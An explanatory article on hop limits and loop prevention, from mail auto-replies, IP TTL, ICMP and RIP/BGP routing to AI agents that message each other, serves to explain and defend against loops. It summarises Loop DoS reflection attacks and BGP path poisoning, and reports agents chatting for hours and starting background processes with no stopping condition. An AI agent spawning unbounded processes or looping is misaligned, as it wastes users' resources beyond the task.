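# Hop limits and loop prevention in automated messaging, from internet routers to AI agents

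## How automated messages come to circulate without end

Programs that forward or answer messages can keep triggering one another indefinitely with nobody reading the messages. Out-of-office responders are a common example. Suppose Ann emails Ben and then leaves on holiday, and Ben is away too. Ben's responder sends Ann a notice, Ann's responder answers it like any other mail, and Ben's responder replies to that answer with another notice. Microsoft's *Mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in Exchange 2010*, a support article for its mail server, describes this "vicious loop" and warns that it can grow into a denial of service, where the servers become too busy for their ordinary work. Microsoft left automatic replies off by default in that product for this reason, and according to the article, Exchange has no guaranteed way to prevent the loop.

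Engineers have dealt with endlessly circulating messages in internet routers, web proxies, internet telephony and cloud services, and have written rules and built counters to contain them since at least 1981. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides the next step, uses tools and can send messages, now also write to one another. Whether the existing rules and counters can stop a runaway exchange between agents depends on the kind of exchange.

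### Forwarding loops, reply loops and fan-out

In a forwarding loop, systems pass the same message around in a circle. For example, mailbox A forwards to B, B forwards to C, and C forwards back to A. Internet packets loop in the same way when two routers' tables point to each other. Each transfer from one system to the next is a hop. The message may pick up extra lines on the way, but it remains the same message.

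In a reply loop, two or more automated systems answer each other, as Ann's and Ben's responders do. Each answer is a new message with its own identifier and often its own wording, which is much of the reason reply loops are hard to stop.

Fan-out means that one incoming message causes several outgoing ones. A mailing list does this by design, and it is harmless until some of the outgoing messages trigger more. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard, uses the programmers' term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a bug in which one message causes several, each of which triggers the same bug again. For example, if a list's subscribers include ten badly built responders that reply to the list's own address, one post brings ten automatic replies. The list sends each reply to all the subscribers, and the next round can bring a hundred.

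### The multiplication factor

Whether such traffic dies out depends mainly on the multiplication factor, *m*, which is the average number of further automated messages that each message sets off. On average, the first message sets off *m* others, those set off *m*^2, and the *n*th round contains *m*^*n*.

When *m* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the expected total, counting the first message, is 1/(1 − *m*). The total is two messages at *m* = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A responder can therefore answer a good deal of automated mail without starting an endless exchange, though the margin is thin when *m* is close to 1. At *m* = 1, with exactly one answer to every message, traffic continues at a constant level, as it does between Ann and Ben. Above 1, traffic grows, and a round exceeds a hundred messages after seven steps at *m* = 2 and after 49 steps at *m* = 1.1.

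Because *m* is an average, a chain can end early by chance even where *m* is above 1, if responders answer some messages and skip others. Months without a runaway chain therefore do not prove that a system is safe. The factor also measures messages per round, not per second. At *m* = 1, two servers that answer within a millisecond can saturate a network link, while two people's responders that run once a day would only be a nuisance.

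### Four kinds of remedy

Designers have four kinds of device against this, and the devices differ in the information they need and in who has to comply.

A counter in the message needs the least information. The sender sets a number, the hop limit, which older internet protocols call time to live (TTL). Each system that passes the message on must lower the number by one, and none may raise it. When the number reaches zero, the message goes no further. No system has to recognise the message, remember it or know the route. If only one system in a circle of five lowers the number and the others leave it unchanged, the message still stops, but after five times as many hops.

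A path record is a list, carried in the message, of the systems it has passed through. A system that finds its own name on the list refuses the message, so a forwarding loop ends after one lap instead of continuing until a hop counter runs out. For this to work, each system must have a stable, unique name, and every system along the way must leave the list intact. The list also grows with each hop and shows later recipients the route, which some operators would rather keep private.

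An automation marker is a label saying that a machine sent the message, so that other machines can decline to answer. The message's type can serve as the marker. IETF's *RFC 792* (1981) defines ICMP, the format in which internet machines report delivery problems to one another, and forbids ICMP messages about ICMP messages to avoid an "infinite regress". Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the replies machines send to echo requests, which test whether they are reachable. A correction in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2008) narrows it to messages about ICMP errors. Oikarinen and Reed (1993), in *Internet Relay Chat Protocol*, gave online chat a separate message type, NOTICE, which no program may answer automatically. The rule, which RubyDoc.info's *IRC::Messages::NoticeMessage* reproduces, already covers programs with "either an AI or other interactive program" in control. Email uses the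 Auto-Submitted header field for the same purpose.

A marker works only if the sender applies it and the receiver acts on it. Ann and Ben need this in only one direction. If Ben's responder marks its notices and Ann's responder ignores marked mail, the exchange ends after a single notice. If Ann's responder answers marked mail anyway, the exchange ends only if its answers are also marked and Ben's responder ignores them.

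A receiver that remembers what it has received can stop a loop without the other side's cooperation. A duplicate check stores the identifiers or contents of earlier messages and discards repeats. A rate guard limits how many messages a sender may send, or a pair of senders may exchange, in a given time. Exchange keeps a simple memory of this kind. According to Microsoft's *Understanding and troubleshooting Out of Office (OOF) replies*, it sends each sender only one automatic reply, however many messages that sender writes. In the example, Ben's server sends his notice, Ann's responder answers it, and Ben's server sends nothing more. The total is three messages, including Ann's original.

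A receiver that relies on memory to stop a loop has to recognize the looping messages. A duplicate check works only if something stays the same from one message to the next, and a per-sender limit works only if the sender's address doesn't change. A rate limit may also only slow the loop, since ten messages an hour is still 240 a day.

### What a hop limit bounds

How much protection a counter gives can be worked out exactly. Suppose that every message causes *b* others, that each of those inherits the counter of the message that caused it, less one, and that a message carrying zero causes nothing further. The first message starts with the limit *H*. It causes *b* messages carrying H − 1, those cause b² messages carrying H − 2, and the last round, carrying zero, contains b^H. The total including the first is

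1 + b + b² + … + b^H.

For *b* = 1 every term is 1 and the total is H + 1. A limit of 10 then allows 11 messages. For any other *b* the sum equals (b^(H+1) − 1)/(b − 1), so with *b* = 2 the same limit of 10 allows 2,047 messages, of which 1,024 belong to the last round. With *b* = 3 it allows 88,573. (Protocols differ over whether a message that reaches zero still gets delivered, which shifts the count by one round.)

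A hop limit bounds the depth of a chain but not its volume. The number of messages a limit allows depends on *b*, the number of new messages each message triggers, which the hop counter does not measure. An administrator therefore cannot tell whether a limit of 10 is modest without knowing *b*. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds ten messages where *b* = 1, but where *b* = 2 it raises the total to more than two million. To bound the volume, a designer has to restrict the fan-out as well, or count messages across the whole chain.

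### Why a fresh reply escapes the counter

The calculation depended on each message inheriting the previous one's counter. This happens automatically in a forwarding loop, because the same message keeps circulating. A reply is a new message, and the software that sends it normally sets a new counter to the full starting value. Two systems that answer each other can therefore continue forever without any message coming near its limit.

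Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) showed in *Loopy Hell(ow)* that this happens on a large scale on the public internet. One of their examples involves two servers of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. An attacker sends server A an error message with server B's address forged as the sender. A responds by sending an error message to B, and B responds to that with an error message to A. Every router between them lowers each packet's TTL, as it should, but the packet arrives with its TTL still well above zero. The receiving server then sends a new packet with a full TTL, so the loop goes, in the paper's words, "unnoticed by IP's TTL mechanism".

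Let A(x) be server A's response to message *x*, and B(x) be server B's. If A answers *r* with *s*, and B answers *s* with *r*, then B(A(r)) = r and the two servers never stop replying to each other. Some cycles are longer, with four different responses before the first one returns. The messages in a loop do not have to match exactly. Two DNS responses may contain different addresses and still provoke the same behaviour, so Pan and colleagues grouped responses by meaning before searching for cycles. A search for identical messages would have missed some loops, and a duplicate check that compares exact contents would miss them too.

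The researchers' scans found about 296,000 servers open to this abuse. For DNS and the protocols for clock synchronisation and simple file transfer, the vulnerable servers formed more than 5.3 billion potential pairs, and tests on a random sample indicated that 87.9 per cent of the pairs would loop. A single forged packet starts each loop, and CISPA, the researchers' institute, notes in *Loop DoS* that the attacker cannot stop it afterwards.

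The principle behind automation markers, that a machine should not answer an error with an error, goes back at least to the ICMP rule of 1981. Yet Pan and colleagues found few standards that deal with such loops explicitly, and they found implementations that did not follow the advice where it existed. Some older services answer any message they receive, whether it is a request or a response. Loops even formed between servers running different protocols, so fixing one protocol does not prevent all of them.

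A counter can limit a reply loop if the program writing each reply sets the reply's counter to one less than that of the message it answers. To do this, the program has to keep track of which message it is answering. Email already provides part of this, since Moore asks automatic responders to include the fields that identify the earlier message, but those fields contain no count.

### Agents that write to each other

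AI agents make reply loops easier to start and harder to recognise. A DNS server reacts to a fixed set of message types, whereas an agent reads free text and can treat nearly any message as a reason to answer. It writes each answer anew, so a check for identical messages catches little. Agents also often lack the reasons people have to stop, such as boredom or a sense that the matter is closed. An agent typically runs whenever a message arrives, so even a polite closing remark can prompt another reply. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) adds that conversations between agents lack a human to ground and steer them. In its tests, agents sometimes dropped their assigned roles and mirrored the other party, especially after about seven turns.

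In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), the journalist Evan Ratliff describes this happening at a small company he staffed with AI agents. He recounts that the agents did nothing until some event triggered them, and that each agent's message then triggered the others. One would mention a weekend hike, another would praise the trail, a third would join in, and the conversation could last for hours, until the account ran out of credits. The trade magazine R&D World reports that in one episode, a joke about a company offsite led to more than 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credits. That is about one message every 48 seconds, a trivial load for a mail server, but at roughly 20 cents a message, the expense becomes a problem long before the traffic does.

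Anthropic had a similar experience with two agents that ran a shop in its office, a shopkeeper called Claudius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report, says that staff sometimes came in to find the two had chatted all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also found that agents with email and chat access were prone to conversational loops that consume resources. The same agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

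Ratliff and Anthropic both got the behaviour under control by instructing the model. Ratliff told agents to contribute to a given conversation only once or twice. This is a better bound than a hop limit because it restricts volume. Five agents with two messages each can produce at most ten messages, whatever the fan-out. But no separate program enforces the limit, so it holds only as long as each model follows its instructions.

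Software can recognise some loops from their content, but an exchange can also run on without repeating itself. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, let two models answer each other for 25 turns each, starting from 50 different opening sentences. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition. The researchers could detect this automatically by converting each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and flagging any conversation in which successive messages stayed very close together for three steps. The other 15 conversations ran to the step limit without settling into repeated text, so a repetition detector would not have stopped them. The models were old, had not been trained as assistants, and had no instructions or means of ending the exchange, so we can infer little about current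 agents from these proportions.

Better models can make loops harder to detect. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" among sales agents, in which every turn is fluent and on topic but repeats a rejected approach in new words. A filter tuned to catch these loops might also cut off real negotiations, which return to the same points too. A limit that does not depend on content is safer, provided it applies to the right thing. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), an effective bound must cover the feedback path, the route by which an agent's output comes back as its input. A cap on the steps one agent takes before it replies would not cover the path between Ratliff's agents, because every incoming message starts a new count. The credit balance did cover it, and the conversations ended when the money ran out.

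## The hop counter in internet packets

Every packet that crosses the internet carries a hop limit. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), the specification of what is now IPv4, called this field Time to Live and described its value as a "self destruct time limit". The field has eight bits, so its value runs from 0 to 255, and it was originally measured in seconds. The sender set the value, every machine that handled the packet subtracted the time it had spent, and a machine that found the field at zero had to destroy the packet.

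The limit was meant to clear undeliverable packets out of the network and to cap the age of any packet still travelling. The cap mattered for TCP, the protocol that assembles packets into a reliable stream, because a packet that arrives very late can be mistaken for part of a newer transfer.

The time-to-live field came to count hops instead of seconds because of a rounding rule. Postel required each machine to subtract at least one, even if it had held the packet for only a few thousandths of a second. Routers, the machines that pass packets from one network to the next, were nearly always that fast, so in practice the field counted routers. *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995) says the field served "somewhat schizophrenically" as both a hop limit and a time limit. Baker still required every router to subtract at least one but reluctantly made subtracting for elapsed time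 optional. Router makers had argued that timing was hard to build, that hardly anyone did it, and that nobody had documented a case of TCP data being damaged without it. Baker gave the last argument little weight, since such damage would be rare and hard to reproduce, but made timing optional because two useful tools worked properly only if the field was a pure hop count.

IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, no longer measures a packet's lifetime in seconds. Deering and Hinden (2017) call the field Hop Limit in *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*. It still has eight bits, and each machine that forwards the packet subtracts exactly one. They add that very few IPv4 systems, if any, had ever enforced a lifetime in seconds, so the new name matched existing practice.

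### From sender to discard

A packet's starting hop count has to be an estimate, because the number of routers on its path isn't known in advance. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live* reproduces mid-1990s advice to start at about twice the length of the longest path on the internet. Packets crossing the United States then often passed through 15 to 20 routers, which suggested a value above 40, and 64 was already common.

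A starting hop count that is too low cuts off legitimate traffic. According to manpagez's *TTL details*, two early versions of Unix started TCP packets at 15 and 30, while most Unix systems started the *ping* program's test packets at 255. Users could therefore ping some distant machines that they could not log in to.

Each router subtracts one from the hop counter. If the result is zero, the router discards the packet. Otherwise, it looks up the next machine for that destination and sends the packet on. In IPv4, it must first recompute the header checksum, a number that lets the next machine detect a damaged header, because changing the counter changes the header.

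The 1998 text of the IPv6 standard told routers to discard a packet whose hop limit they had lowered to zero, but it did not cover a packet that arrived with the limit already at zero, an omission recorded in a 2015 entry in the RFC Editor's list of corrections. In eight-bit arithmetic, zero minus one can wrap round to 255, which would reset the packet to the maximum hop limit. Deering and Hinden's later text covers both cases.

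After discarding a packet, the router sends a Time Exceeded notice to the packet's sender. Postel (1981) set out the notice's format in *Internet Control Message Protocol* (RFC 792). It contains the discarded packet's header and the first 64 bits of its data, enough for the sender's machine to work out which program the packet came from. Postel wrote that a router "may" send the notice. Baker made it compulsory in 1995, though an operator can switch it off. The only reason Baker gave was that traceroute, a diagnostic tool, depends on the notice.

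Traceroute finds the path to a destination by deliberately sending packets whose hop limits run out along the way. It first sends a packet with a limit of 1. The first router lowers the limit to zero, discards the packet and returns a notice with its own address as the sender. The second router does the same to a packet with a limit of 2, the third to one with a limit of 3, and so on until the destination itself answers. The notices give the user a record of the path, although no router had to write its name into the packets traceroute sent. Baker also forbids a router to discard an ordinary packet early just because it can predict that the next router will lower the limit to zero. Otherwise, the wrong router could report the loss. If the path contains a loop, traceroute's output lists the same routers repeatedly.

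### A packet caught between two routers

Bruns (2020), in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6-based Residential Broadband Networks*, describes how two routers can end up sending a packet back and forth without anyone making an obvious mistake. An internet provider has a block of addresses for its customers. Router A, on the side of the wider internet, sends everything for that block to router B. Router B knows the individual customers' addresses and sends everything else to A by default. This works for customers' addresses, but a packet for an unused address in the block goes from A to B, matches no customer, and goes back to A. When Bruns probed one German cable network, 84 per cent of the responses came from the network's own routers and reported expired hop limits.

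Suppose a packet starts at 64 and ten routers each subtract one before it reaches A, so it arrives with 54. A lowers this to 53 and sends the packet to B, B lowers it to 52 and sends it back, and so on. The packet crosses the link for the last time with a 1 in the field. B then subtracts one, gets zero, and discards the packet. By then it has crossed the link 53 times, 27 towards B and 26 towards A. If each crossing takes a millisecond, the loop lasts about a twentieth of a second.

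The counter has ended the loop, but one packet has used as much of the link's capacity as 53 packets normally would. A sender who directs one megabit per second at unused addresses puts 53 megabits per second on the link, counting both directions. The sender also chooses the starting value. A higher value lets ordinary packets reach more distant places, but it also lets a loop run longer. The same packet would cross the link 244 times if it started at 255, but only four times if it started at 15, the value used by the early Unix system.

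### A router that does not subtract

If only A lowers the counter, the packet crosses the link 106 times instead of 53. If neither router lowers it, the packet circulates until someone repairs the routes or an overloaded link drops it. Every later packet for an unused address circulates too, so at a hundred new packets a second, 6,000 are continuously crossing the link after one minute. Baker had this case in mind when calling the hop count critical to ensuring that routing problems can't "melt down the network".

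Routers do subtract, and according to the manual on manpagez, users should expect each one to lower the field by exactly one. Router owners have little reason to skip the subtraction. It takes almost no work, and the packet usually belongs to somebody else, so the owner gains nothing by keeping it alive. Skipping it would fill the owner's own links whenever a loop formed, and would hide the router from the traceroutes that the owner's engineers run. A sender who wants packets to travel further doesn't need a router that skips the subtraction either, and can start the field at 255.

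The way router makers implemented the 1981 standard supports this explanation. The standard called for routers both to subtract one from the counter and to time packets in seconds. Router makers left out the timing, which was hard to build and whose absence would mostly have hurt other people's TCP connections. They kept the subtraction, which was easy to build and protected the router's own network.

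### How common packet loops are

Because the counter limits the harm each loop does, loops can remain in place for a long time. *Hidden Treasures* (2019) collected Time Exceeded notices from internet-wide scans in the last week of August 2018 and ran traceroutes towards the addresses that had triggered them. It found 167,000 distinct loops in 13,900 networks, including some at the researchers' own internet provider, and most seemed to persist when the researchers checked again. It also raised the question of whether anyone uses the addresses that the loops cut off. Loops that cut off only unused addresses would draw no complaints.

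Koch, Hiesgen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more recent survey, described in *Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing*. They sent more than 28 billion echo requests, the packets that *ping* sends, from a single point in Europe, mostly in October and November 2024. Each request went to the all-zeros address of a block, which a router attached to that block should answer. The researchers also wrote the target address into each request, so they could match any reply to its target even when the reply came from an unrelated address.

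To count loops, the researchers scanned the publicly announced IPv6 space, divided into blocks of the smallest size that networks normally announce to one another. Requests to 141 million of these blocks, about one per cent of those scanned, ended in a loop. This figure overstates the number of separate faults, because the loops involved only about 43,000 router addresses, in more than 5,000 networks and 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the routers accounted for one looping block each, while a few accounted for more than a million. The survey is also a poor measure of harm to ordinary users, since the typical looping block is one that a customer has received but never used.

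Normally such a request produces one Time Exceeded notice, and the extra load stays on the link between the two routers. But at about 11,000 of the router addresses, one request produced more than one notice. Koch and colleagues traced the worst cases to a firmware bug that makes some routers copy a looping packet as they forward it. The copies also loop and are copied again, and each one that expires can trigger its own notice. The highest count was 258,399 notices for a single request, from a router in Germany. A packet that enters a loop with 54 hops left has more than enough hops for eighteen doublings, which would be enough to produce that many notices (2^18 is 262,144).

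In this example of the fan-out problem, the hop limit worked as designed on every copy, but the total still grew a quarter of a million times over. Nearly all the multiples were below ten, but an attacker needs only one extreme case. The notices go to the sender address given in the request, which an attacker can set to a victim's address. A lower hop limit helps a good deal. If the packets double on every lap between the two routers, starting two hops lower halves the number of copies. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone scanning the network use a small limit, such as 64.

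Loops can also multiply traffic without any copying bug. Pan and colleagues describe earlier work by Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda on censorship devices that detect queries about banned websites and inject false answers. If such a device is inside a packet loop, it receives the same query on every lap and can answer it each time. The hop limit eventually stops the query, but the injected answers are new packets, sent to whatever address is listed as the query's sender.

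One line of configuration on the customer's router fixes the underlying loop. It adds a null route, an instruction to discard packets for the whole assigned block. Routers use the most specific route that matches an address, so packets for addresses in use still follow their own routes, and the router discards the rest instead of sending them back to the provider. Koch and colleagues wrote to 5,340 network operators about their findings. By May 2025, 7.7 million of the 141 million loops, about five per cent, had disappeared, across 263 networks. An unfixed loop causes little trouble for the people responsible for it.

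### Why nobody reports a lost error report

The Time Exceeded notice is a new packet with a fresh counter, and it can go astray too. If the original packet carried a false sender address in another looping block, the notice circles there until its own counter runs out. If the router that discarded it sent a notice about that loss, and that notice also went astray, routers could go on sending notices about lost notices indefinitely.

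The narrower form of Postel's ban on ICMP messages about ICMP messages, which covers only errors, prevents this. *Re: ICMP specification* (1998), a message on a NetBSD mailing list, quotes the rule in Baker's requirements that a router must not send an ICMP error as the result of receiving one. The router may still report that an echo request has expired. According to the same message, most programmers had read the 1981 text this way from the start. Under the rule, the loss of an error notice triggers no further notice, so the chain ends after one report.

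Two smaller rules limit the number of first reports. When a router has split a packet into fragments, only a problem with the first fragment may cause a notice. Baker also does not require a notice for a packet sent to a group of receivers, because copies can expire at many routers at once and the sender would otherwise hear from all of them.

The rule is easy to follow because the first byte of every ICMP message gives its type, so any machine that handles ICMP can tell an error from an echo request without interpreting the rest.

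### Servers that answer each other's errors

Programs that run on top of the packet network, such as the DNS servers in the previous section, share no type field, and many of them reply to error messages with more error messages. The hop limit cannot stop these exchanges because each reply starts with a new hop limit.

Pan and colleagues looked for such servers in January 2024. They wrote about 25 to 30 test messages for each of three protocols: DNS, NTP (which sets computers' clocks) and TFTP (a simple file-transfer protocol). A correct server should ignore many of these messages, such as error reports and replies to requests it had never sent. They sorted the servers' replies into groups by meaning, sent samples from each group to all the servers, and drew a graph of which kind of message triggered which. A closed path in the graph meant that two servers might keep replying to each other.

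To check, the researchers sampled 100 pairs from each closed path and relayed the messages between the two servers through a machine of their own, at no more than three packets a second. They counted a pair as looping once more than 25 packets had passed. That is good evidence that a loop starts and sustains itself, although a server with a generous rate guard might still stop it later. For six older protocols, which by design answer almost anything, they sampled pairs at random. Combining the scans with these tests gives the figure of 296,000 vulnerable servers:

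| Protocol | Servers that might loop | Sampled pairs that looped | Estimated vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 |
| NTP | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 |
| Six older protocols | about 124,000 | 78.1% | about 96,000 |

The causes of the loops differ by protocol. The largest group in DNS, nearly 99,000 addresses before testing, came mainly from censorship equipment in Iran that reacts to answers as well as questions. All the NTP and TFTP loops consisted of error messages. Some of the NTP loops probably stem from a popular time server's flaw that became public in 2009. The TFTP loops occurred even though, under that protocol's standard, an error message "is not acknowledged".

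The standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP therefore already contained a version of the ICMP rule, but the programs broke it. This fault is harder to notice than a router's failure to decrement the hop counter, which causes trouble on the router's own network as soon as a loop forms. A server that answers error messages can work normally for years, until somebody forges a packet that starts a loop.

Sometimes a server cannot follow the rule even if its programmers intend it to. Pan and colleagues connected a DNS server and a TFTP server in a laboratory and sent the DNS server a TFTP error. The DNS server treated it as a malformed query and replied with its own error, which the TFTP server treated as a malformed request. Neither program could recognise the other's message as an error. It is safer not to reply to anything malformed, although this makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose.

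Another possible remedy uses the port number, which identifies the program on a machine that a packet is for. Servers use fixed ports, such as 53 for DNS, while a client normally picks a temporary one. Servers could stop these loops by ignoring requests sent from another server's port. The port would then serve as an automation marker that every packet already carries. However, some legitimate programs also send requests from fixed ports. A widely used time server does this by default when it contacts its peers, and older DNS servers may do the same. Rate guards help less, since an attacker can restart a stopped loop with one more packet.

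Some servers make loops worse by sending several answers to each message. About 1,900 servers for Chargen, an old protocol that returns arbitrary text, did this. Most sent two to nine answers, and a few sent hundreds. If such a server is in a loop, each extra answer can start another loop, so the number of parallel loops can grow exponentially.

The researchers told the affected manufacturers in December 2023 and then began notifying operators. By February 2024, Broadcom, Honeywell, Microsoft, MikroTik and Brother had confirmed the flaw in some of their products. CISPA knew of no real attack when it announced the findings that March. Confirming the flaw does not fix equipment already in use, however, and Pan and colleagues suspected that products no longer supported by their makers, including old Cisco routers and Zyxel firewalls, were also affected. Corrected software was also available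 for the time-server flaw of 2009, but fifteen years later the scans were probably still finding machines without it.

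## How routing protocols keep loops from forming

A hop limit stops a looping packet but leaves the loop in place for the next one. To prevent loops, routers need consistent routing tables, so they exchange messages about which destinations they can reach and how far away they are. These messages can also cause loops. A router bases its announcements on the ones it receives, so an outdated distance can pass from router to router and return to its source as if it were new.

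The Routing Information Protocol (RIP), an old and simple protocol used inside one organisation's network, shows this problem most plainly. In *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998), each router keeps a table that lists, for each destination, a distance and the neighbour to send packets to. Every 30 seconds, it sends the whole table to its neighbours. A router that receives an entry adds the distance across the link, normally 1, and adopts the route if the total is less than its current distance. It also accepts a longer distance from the neighbour its current route goes through, because otherwise distances could only fall. A distance of 16, which Malkin calls "infinity", means the destination is unreachable.

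### Counting to infinity

Three routers are connected in a chain, A–B–C, and a network N is directly connected to C. C's distance to N is 1, B's is 2 and A's is 3. The link between B and C then fails. B detects the failure at once and marks N as unreachable, but before B's next update goes out, A sends its own regular update, which still gives a distance of 3. B adds 1 and records a route of length 4 through A, because A's update doesn't show that A's route went through B.

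| | B's distance to N | A's distance to N |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 2, via C | 3, via B |
| After the failure | 16 | 3, via B |
| Round 1 | 4, via A | 5, via B |
| Round 2 | 6, via A | 7, via B |
| Round 3 | 8, via A | 9, via B |
| Round 4 | 10, via A | 11, via B |
| Round 5 | 12, via A | 13, via B |
| Round 6 | 14, via A | 15, via B |
| Round 7 | 16 | 16 |

At one round every 30 seconds, the count takes between three and three and a half minutes. During that time, packets for N bounce between A and B until their hop limits run out.

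The count ends only because 16 is the ceiling, and a higher ceiling would make it longer. B's distance after *k* rounds is 2*k* + 2, so a ceiling of 256 would take 127 rounds, or just over an hour. But the low ceiling also prevents RIP from using any path longer than 15 hops. An operator who counts each slow link as 5 hops, to keep traffic off them, can have no more than three on a path. RIP's designers accepted this limit because they already thought the protocol unsuitable for larger networks.

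A backup route shortens the count but doesn't prevent it. In Malkin's example, three routers lose a short route to a destination, but one of them also has a direct link to it with a cost of 10. The routers exchange false distances, starting at 3 and 4, and use the backup link only once those distances have climbed as high as the real distance over it.

### Split horizon and its relatives

Split horizon is a rule that a router must not announce a route to the neighbour it learned the route from. In the chain, A learned its route to N from B, so A leaves N out of its updates to B. After the failure, B receives no false route to N from A, so it keeps its distance to N at 16 and sends that value to A in its next update.

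With poisoned reverse, A does mention N to B, but gives the distance as 16, meaning unreachable. Malkin considers this safer. If A and B already route to N through each other, advertising a distance of 16 breaks the loop immediately, whereas if they omit the route, the wrong entries remain until they time out after 180 seconds. But poisoned reverse makes messages longer. On a campus backbone, the router for one building would have to list every other building's networks as unreachable through itself. Malkin therefore lets router makers use the plain form instead.

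Both forms prevent loops between two routers but not among three. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, and C again connects directly to N. A and B each reach N through C, at a distance of 2. C then loses its connection to N and announces a distance of 16 to both, but the message to B is lost.

1. A now has 16, while B still has 2, via C.
2. B announces 2 to A. Split horizon permits this, because B got the route from C. A records 3, via B.
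3. A announces 3 to C, which is also permissible, because A got the route from B. C records 4, via A.
4. C announces 4 to B. B's route goes through C, so B has to accept the longer distance and records 5.

Each lap adds three, and C reaches 16 after fourteen announcements, counting from B's first. Poisoned reverse does not help, because its 16s travel round the circle in the opposite direction. For example, A sends a 16 to B, but B ignores it because B's route goes through C.

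Triggered updates spread word of a lost link faster. When a router changes its distance for a route, it sends an update almost immediately instead of waiting for its next regular one. Neighbours whose routes go through that router then do the same, so the change spreads back along all the routes that depended on the lost link. According to Malkin, counting to infinity would never happen if the rest of the system stood still during this cascade. But regular updates continue, and one from a router that the cascade has not yet reached can restore the dead route. Triggered updates can also overload a network, so Malkin requires a random wait of one to five seconds between them.

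With a hold-down timer, a router that loses a route refuses other neighbours' offers of a route to the same destination for a fixed period. In the circle, A would ignore B's late update with its outdated distance of 2, and C's next regular update would probably correct B before the period ended. But A would also refuse a genuine backup route during that time. Malkin's standard does not use hold-down, and lets a new route replace a dead one at once. Some teaching material, such as Network Fundamentals' *RIP (Routing Information Protocol)*, instead uses the term for RIP's ordinary 180-second timeout.

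### The path record in BGP

RIP needs all these additions because a distance doesn't show which routers it depends on. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which exchanges routes between the separate networks that make up the internet, supplies this information in a path record. There were more than 75,000 of these networks in 2025, each with a number, according to APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

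Under *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), a router that announces a route to another network adds its own network's number to the front of the path. Announcements inside a network leave the path unchanged. A router that receives a route from outside rejects it if its own network's number appears anywhere in the path.

Suppose network 10 owns a block of addresses and connects to network 20. Networks 20, 30 and 40 all connect to one another, and 40 prefers to send its traffic through 30 because that is cheaper.

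| Announcement | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 20 accepts |
| 20 to 30 | 20 10 | 30 accepts |
| 30 to 40 | 30 20 10 | 40 accepts |
| 40 to 20 | 40 30 20 10 | 20 finds its own number and rejects |

If the link between 10 and 20 now fails, 20 needs another route. Under RIP, it might have accepted 40's outdated distance and started a count to infinity, but under BGP it rejects 40's route because that route goes through 20. This check catches loops of any size without a low limit on path length. Networks may still try a few outdated paths before giving up, but if they all perform the check, no path can pass through the same network twice, so they soon run out of paths to try.

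### Operators who switch the check off

Some operators need to accept routes that contain their own number. A company might use one number for several branch offices that reach each other only through a central hub. Each branch would then discard the other branches' routes because they contain that number. Extreme Networks' *Looped AS_Path Attribute*, a router manual page, gives hub-and-spoke layouts as a reason for a setting that accepts such routes. *look for BGP routes containing local AS#*, a message on a network operators' mailing list, quotes the passage in the BGP standard that puts routers configured this way "outside the scope of this document".

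Operators have used this freedom for a long time. *AS Path Loops in practice*, a 2003 message on the same list, gives real paths in which a number recurs, such as one containing 12064, 22773, and then 12064 again. A network split into two separate parts would produce the same record, so these paths don't prove that packets were going in circles.

Extreme Networks' routers can also limit how many times the network's own number may appear in a path. A loop can then repeat a few times before the check stops it, much as with a hop limit. Without such a limit, the path can keep growing. In *Crafting endless AS paths in BGP*, Bernat demonstrated this with a confederation, a large network that its operator has divided into parts but outsiders see as one. The same two numbers alternated in the path again and again. BGP sets no maximum path length, so a path can grow until it no longer fits into a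 message, but on one type of Cisco router software, the BGP process crashed well before that point.

### Missing and forged numbers

If somebody removes a network's number from the path, that network can no longer detect the loop. Suppose that 40, in the earlier example, deletes 20 from the path before sending network 20 the announcement. Network 20 receives the path 40 30 10, which doesn't contain its own number, so it doesn't reject the route. If it chooses this route, its packets for the block go to 40, then to 30, and then back to 20.

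Under Rekhter's standard, a router that combines several routes into one for a larger block of addresses may leave some of the networks' numbers out of the record if the administrator is satisfied that no loop can result. The router should then mark the route so that others can tell the record may be incomplete.

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026) warn in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* that attackers may also remove their own number to hide their part in spreading a route. The receiving router can catch this by comparing the first number in the path with the number of the neighbour that sent it. Rekhter made this comparison optional. It needs an exception for certain route servers at internet exchanges, which pass routes on without adding their own number. Because it checks only the first number, it would not detect that network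 40 had deleted network 20's number further down the list.

Adding a number does a different kind of harm. If an attacker adds 20 to a path that never went through network 20, that network treats the route as a loop and rejects it. The IETF draft standard *Enhanced AS-Loop Detection* (2025) calls this path poisoning and describes it as a way to keep chosen networks from carrying a route. The victim may never find out. According to a later version of the draft (Chen, 2026), most routers record nothing when they discard such routes unless an engineer has turned on debugging.

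### Signed paths

*BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) adds digital signatures to the path record. Each network signs with a private key, and others can check the signature using a certificate in a public directory. According to APNIC's article, each signature covers the block of addresses, the number of the network that will receive the announcement, and all the earlier signatures.

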